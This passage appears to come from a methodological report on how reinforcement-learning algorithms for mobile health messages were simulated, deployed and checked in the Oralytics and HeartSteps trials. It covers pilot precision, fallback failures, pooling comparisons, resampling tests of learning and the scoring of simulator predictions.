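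Staged exposure begins with artificial inputs and then moves to a small pilot. Ghosh and colleagues recommend it mainly for finding technical faults, but a pilot can also expose a large error in the simulated effects. If a pilot used coin flips to decide when to send messages to nine people over ten weeks, the estimated average effect of a message would have a standard error of about 4 seconds. That is too imprecise to measure an effect of 6 seconds, but precise enough to cast doubt on the effects of 20 seconds or more in the first Oralytics simulator. A pilot also causes a delay, and its participants get messages at times that nobody has yet optimised.

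Researchers can test whether learning improves on a simple rule by including a comparison group, such as one that gets messages by coin flip. Each person in the coin-flip group loses 1.5 seconds of brushing per decision if the algorithm would have sent messages three quarters of the time. The comparison also reveals little in a small trial. Participants' average brushing times in the Oralytics trial had a standard deviation of roughly 37 seconds, so detecting a difference of 1.5 seconds with 80 per cent probability would take about 9,500 people per group. Adjusting for how much people brushed beforehand would lower this number, but not to the size of a typical health trial.

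### What went wrong in the Oralytics trial

The Oralytics trial recruited its 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks. An engineering fault corrupted the data of seven participants, so Trella and colleagues analysed the other 72.

Every morning, the system scheduled messages for the next 70 days instead of a single day, so the phone could follow the old schedule if the next one failed to arrive. The team had also prepared two other fallbacks, and it needed all three.

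| Failure | Fallback | Participant-days affected |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down | Follow the last schedule on the phone | 94 |
| The system could not read its database | Decide by coin flip | 7 |
| Data on app use did not arrive | Store the new data but do not learn from them | 8 |

These failures affected about 2 per cent of all participant-days. If a message adds 6 seconds of brushing, the coin flips reduced brushing by at most about 20 seconds over the whole trial.

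The fallbacks could not catch a much larger problem with timing. The app scheduled messages by the brushing times that participants had reported at the start, and never updated those times. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 of the participants. In 47.6 per cent of the windows with both a message and brushing, the person had brushed before the message arrived, so the message could not affect that session. The Oralytics simulators could not have revealed this because they generated one brushing duration per window, with no clock times.

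### Whether full pooling was the right choice

After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a new simulator by fitting a zero-inflated Poisson model to each of the 72 participants' data. This time they could use data to estimate the effects of messages. They compared 500 simulated trials with the real one.

| Measure | Real trial | Refitted simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Windows without brushing | 47.7% | 47.3% |
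| Average brushed session (seconds) | 131.5 | 131.2 |
| Variance of all brushed sessions | 1,777 | 1,791 |
| Variance of users' average brushed sessions | 796 | 834 |
| Within-user variance, all windows | 3,883 | 3,866 |

The published table also gives a variance of 68.8 for participants' average brushing over all windows, which would mean a standard deviation of only 8 seconds. That figure is almost certainly the average brushing time, since 52.3 per cent of 131.5 is 68.8. The correct variance can be calculated from the other figures. The total variance over all windows is 0.523 × 1,777 + 0.523 × 0.477 × 131.5², or about 5,240. Subtracting the within-user variance leaves about 1,360, which gives the standard deviation of 37 seconds used above. The same calculation for the simulator gives a variance of about 1,370. The new simulator therefore splits the variance between users and within users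 almost correctly, at least on the data used to fit it.

The team then ran the deployed algorithm, which used full pooling, and an unpooled version 500 times each. The deployed algorithm averaged 69.72 seconds and the unpooled version 69.38, with standard errors of 0.05. For the 25th percentile of users, the figures were 43.05 and 43.02, which is no detectable difference.

Full pooling still came first, but by only 0.35 seconds. In the 2022 comparison by Trella and colleagues, the linear version of full pooling had led by 4.1 to 5.6 seconds. The later outcome measure subtracts seconds of excessive pressure, and the team had also changed the algorithm's features and starting assumptions. Even so, a gap less than a tenth as large suggests that the early simulator greatly exaggerated how much the choice of algorithm matters. The most likely reason is that messages had large effects in that simulator,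 since the way an algorithm learns when to send messages makes little difference if the messages themselves have little effect.

Even the ranking of the two algorithms is uncertain. If the mislabelled figure is an average, the simulated trials in the team's check averaged 69.17 seconds, apparently with the same pooled algorithm that scored 69.72 here. That unexplained difference is larger than the gap between pooling and no pooling. The simulator also sets any negative message effect to zero, because the team considered it nonsensical that a message could worsen brushing. This favours full pooling, since sending messages to everyone can then never do harm.

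No real participant received the unpooled algorithm, so one simulator is being used to evaluate a choice made with another. Confirming a gap of 0.35 seconds in a real trial would take about 175,000 people in each group. A more practical check is to use the randomised messages to estimate how much effects differ between people. Each participant's estimated effect has a standard error of about 11 seconds. If everyone responded alike, the 72 estimates would have a variance of about 121. If true effects had a standard deviation of 9 seconds, the level at which personalising began to help in the earlier example, the variance would be about 202. These variances have standard errors of roughly 20 and 34, so the trial is just large enough to tell the two cases apart.

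### Testing whether the algorithm learned

An algorithm's estimate of a message's effect can rise for weeks even if messages do nothing, because each update reuses all the earlier data, including any early results that were high by chance. If the true effect is zero and data arrive at a steady rate, an estimate that is positive halfway through the trial has a 75 per cent chance of being positive at the end.

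Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a resampling test to check whether chance could explain such a pattern. Trella and colleagues applied it to Oralytics as follows:

1. Choose a state, such as evenings after a week of poor brushing. In the refitted simulator, remove the average effect of messages in that state and change the effects in other states as little as possible.
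2. Rerun the whole trial, with participants joining on their real start dates and the algorithm updating every Sunday.
3. After each update, divide the algorithm's estimated effect in that state by its standard deviation. The series of results is the learning curve.
4. Repeat this 500 times and compare the real learning curve with the simulated ones. If the real curve moves clearly away from them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

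The team tested 16 states and found evidence of learning for evenings when a participant had averaged about 28 seconds of brushing over the past week, had received messages 20 per cent of the time and had not opened the app the day before. The algorithm had estimated that messages helped in this state, and its curve rose away from the simulated ones.

The real curve also rose in another state, a morning with the same 28 seconds of brushing and unopened app, but with messages sent 45 per cent of the time. The simulated curves looked much the same, so chance alone could explain the apparent learning.

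In a third state, the algorithm learned that messages were ineffective, and the test supported this too. This state covered mornings for people who brushed for about 100 seconds, received messages 45 per cent of the time and had opened the app. The real curve moved away from the curves simulated with no effect, so messages may have reduced brushing there, a possibility the refitted simulator excludes. The result could also come from other states, because the algorithm's linear model estimates all of them together.

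The test depends on the simulator having realistic noise. If simulated brushing varies half as much as real brushing, the simulated curves spread only about half as widely, and an ordinary lucky streak looks like learning. The error in the first Oralytics simulator would therefore have produced false evidence of success. Testing 16 states also makes it more likely that at least one curve will look striking by chance.

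### Personalisation in HeartSteps

The HeartSteps algorithm learned separately for each user, so Ghosh and colleagues could ask whether it had personalised its suggestions. They used up to 90 days of data from each of 91 people, with five decisions a day. In the first week, the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 while the algorithm learned. After that, the algorithm set the probability, between 0.2 and 0.8.

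The team counted a user as apparently personalised if the algorithm's forecast favoured the same action at least 90 per cent of the time. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 met this standard. The team then removed all effects of suggestions and reran the algorithm 500 times for each user. About 20 per cent of the simulated trials had at least 18 such users, so the original result could be due to chance.

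For 17 of the 18 users, the algorithm consistently favoured sending suggestions, and no simulated trial had that many such users. For the other user it consistently favoured sending nothing, and every simulated trial had more than one such user. Without any effects, the algorithm tended to settle on sending nothing, perhaps because its forecasts subtract an allowance for the burden of frequent messages. Thirteen of the 18 users had patterns that rarely or never appeared in their own simulated runs. If "rarely" means less than 5 per cent of the time, chance would produce about three such users among 63.

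The team also tested which information the algorithm had used.

| Feature | Users with a consistent difference | Could chance explain the number? |
|---|---|---|
| Variability of recent steps at that time of day | 39 of 60 | No |
| Being at home or work, or elsewhere | 7 of 12 | No |
| Engagement with the app | 4 of 43 | Yes |

Suggestions mostly looked more useful when a person's step count at that time of day had been steady, and when the person was at home or work. The designers had expected engagement to help, so this result gives them a reason to redefine that feature.

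Unlike the Oralytics version, the HeartSteps test reused the real unexplained variation in each person's data and redrew only the algorithm's actions, which avoids understating the noise. But it kept most features at their recorded values, although suggestions may have influenced them, and it assumed that the algorithm's reward model was correct. The test also does not show that personalisation made anyone walk more. Ghosh and colleagues present it as exploratory.

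### A message quota that was right on average

HeartSteps also sent messages to interrupt long periods of sitting. Every five minutes, an algorithm decided whether to send one to a person who was available and had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. It aimed for an average of 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over such moments. It had to predict how many were still to come, and set the probability to

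remaining quota / (1 + predicted number of remaining moments)

The designers tuned this algorithm on data from the first HeartSteps trial and left its settings fixed. In *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) checked its performance with 82 participants in the next two trials. It averaged 1.49 messages a day, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.37 to 1.61.

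This accuracy came partly from two errors that cancelled out. The prediction of remaining moments was usually too high, so the designers had raised the quota for each four-hour block from 0.5 to 1.8 during tuning. The correction worked for the average participant, but people who took at least 7,500 steps a day received 1.1 messages, while less active people who sat for at least eight hours received 2.0. A test that compared only the overall average with the target would have missed this difference. Meng and colleagues suggest using different settings for different levels of sitting.

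The researchers also found that a time-zone error had sometimes pushed the probability down to its minimum of 0.005. They excluded the worst-affected blocks, 5.4 per cent of the total. Without stored probabilities, they could have mistaken the effects of this error for a failure of the predictions.

### The next Oralytics trial

Trella and colleagues planned a second phase of Oralytics for spring 2025, with a redesigned algorithm. Gullapalli and colleagues describe a randomised controlled trial of Oralytics, apparently this second phase, that was still under way in 2026. In the treatment group, the app sends a message with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns only when to send it, so it no longer needs data, pooled or otherwise, to decide whether to send one.

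For each participant, the new algorithm predicts the next brushing time and schedules the message earlier if the prediction is uncertain. Before deployment, the team tested it on the old brushing records and in a simulator. They measured the share of brushing sessions that began within a set number of hours after the scheduled message time. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, over the times participants had reported. The last column covers the 20 people who had finished the new trial by 20 April 2026.

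| Time allowed | Old records | Simulator | New trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | +3.1 | +0.9 | −7.0 |
| 2 hours | +7.6 | +3.0 | +4.5 |
| 3 hours | +9.9 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| 4 hours | +14.8 | +9.8 | +12.9 |
| 5 hours | +17.8 | +14.3 | +14.2 |

The predictions were good for limits of three hours or more, but neither test predicted the loss at one hour. With 20 people, that loss was not statistically significant. The comparison may also favour the new algorithm, because participants received their messages at the times it chose, and any message that led someone to brush soon afterwards would make those times look better. Better timing also may not improve how well people brush.

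### Recording predictions, scoring them and refitting

A team can make this kind of comparison routinely if it stores its predictions before enrolment, along with the simulator, the algorithm's code and the random seeds. It should run its simulator ensemble with the planned number of participants and record a range for each important quantity, such as the share of zeros, the variances between and within users, the average message effect and its spread, and the reward after two, five and ten weeks.

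Oralytics shows what scoring might look like, although this comparison is retrospective. People did not brush in 53 per cent of windows in ROBAS 3, the study behind the simulator for the deployed algorithm, and in 47.7 per cent of windows in the trial. With 31 people in one study and 72 in the other, that difference is about one standard error. The algorithm started with a noise variance of 3,878, and the within-user variance in the trial was 3,883. These are not quite the same quantity, and the close match is partly luck, but the noise assumption was clearly reasonable.

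The predicted message effect most needs checking against the trial's result, because ROBAS 3 contained no messages. With 72 people, the standard error of the trial's estimate would be a little over one second, so the trial could easily distinguish an effect of 6 seconds from one of 20. Trella and colleagues do not report this estimate in their post-trial paper, and they leave the main health results to a separate, preplanned analysis.

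It makes sense to check the software first, by replaying the logs, and then the simulator's forecasts of brushing without messages, the effects of messages and the learning curve. The team can also rerun the old simulator with the messages that participants received. If it now predicts their brushing well but its original forecast was wrong, the error was probably in the simulated behavior of the algorithm. One deployment can test the variances and effects that produced the ranking of the candidates, but not the ranking itself.

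The errors show what to change when refitting the simulator. For Oralytics, the team would need to add clock times and allow messages to have negative effects, because new data alone would not correct either omission. After checking the new simulator on held-out participants, the team should rerun the original candidate algorithms in both the old and new simulators. If the ranking changes, it should find out which assumption was responsible.
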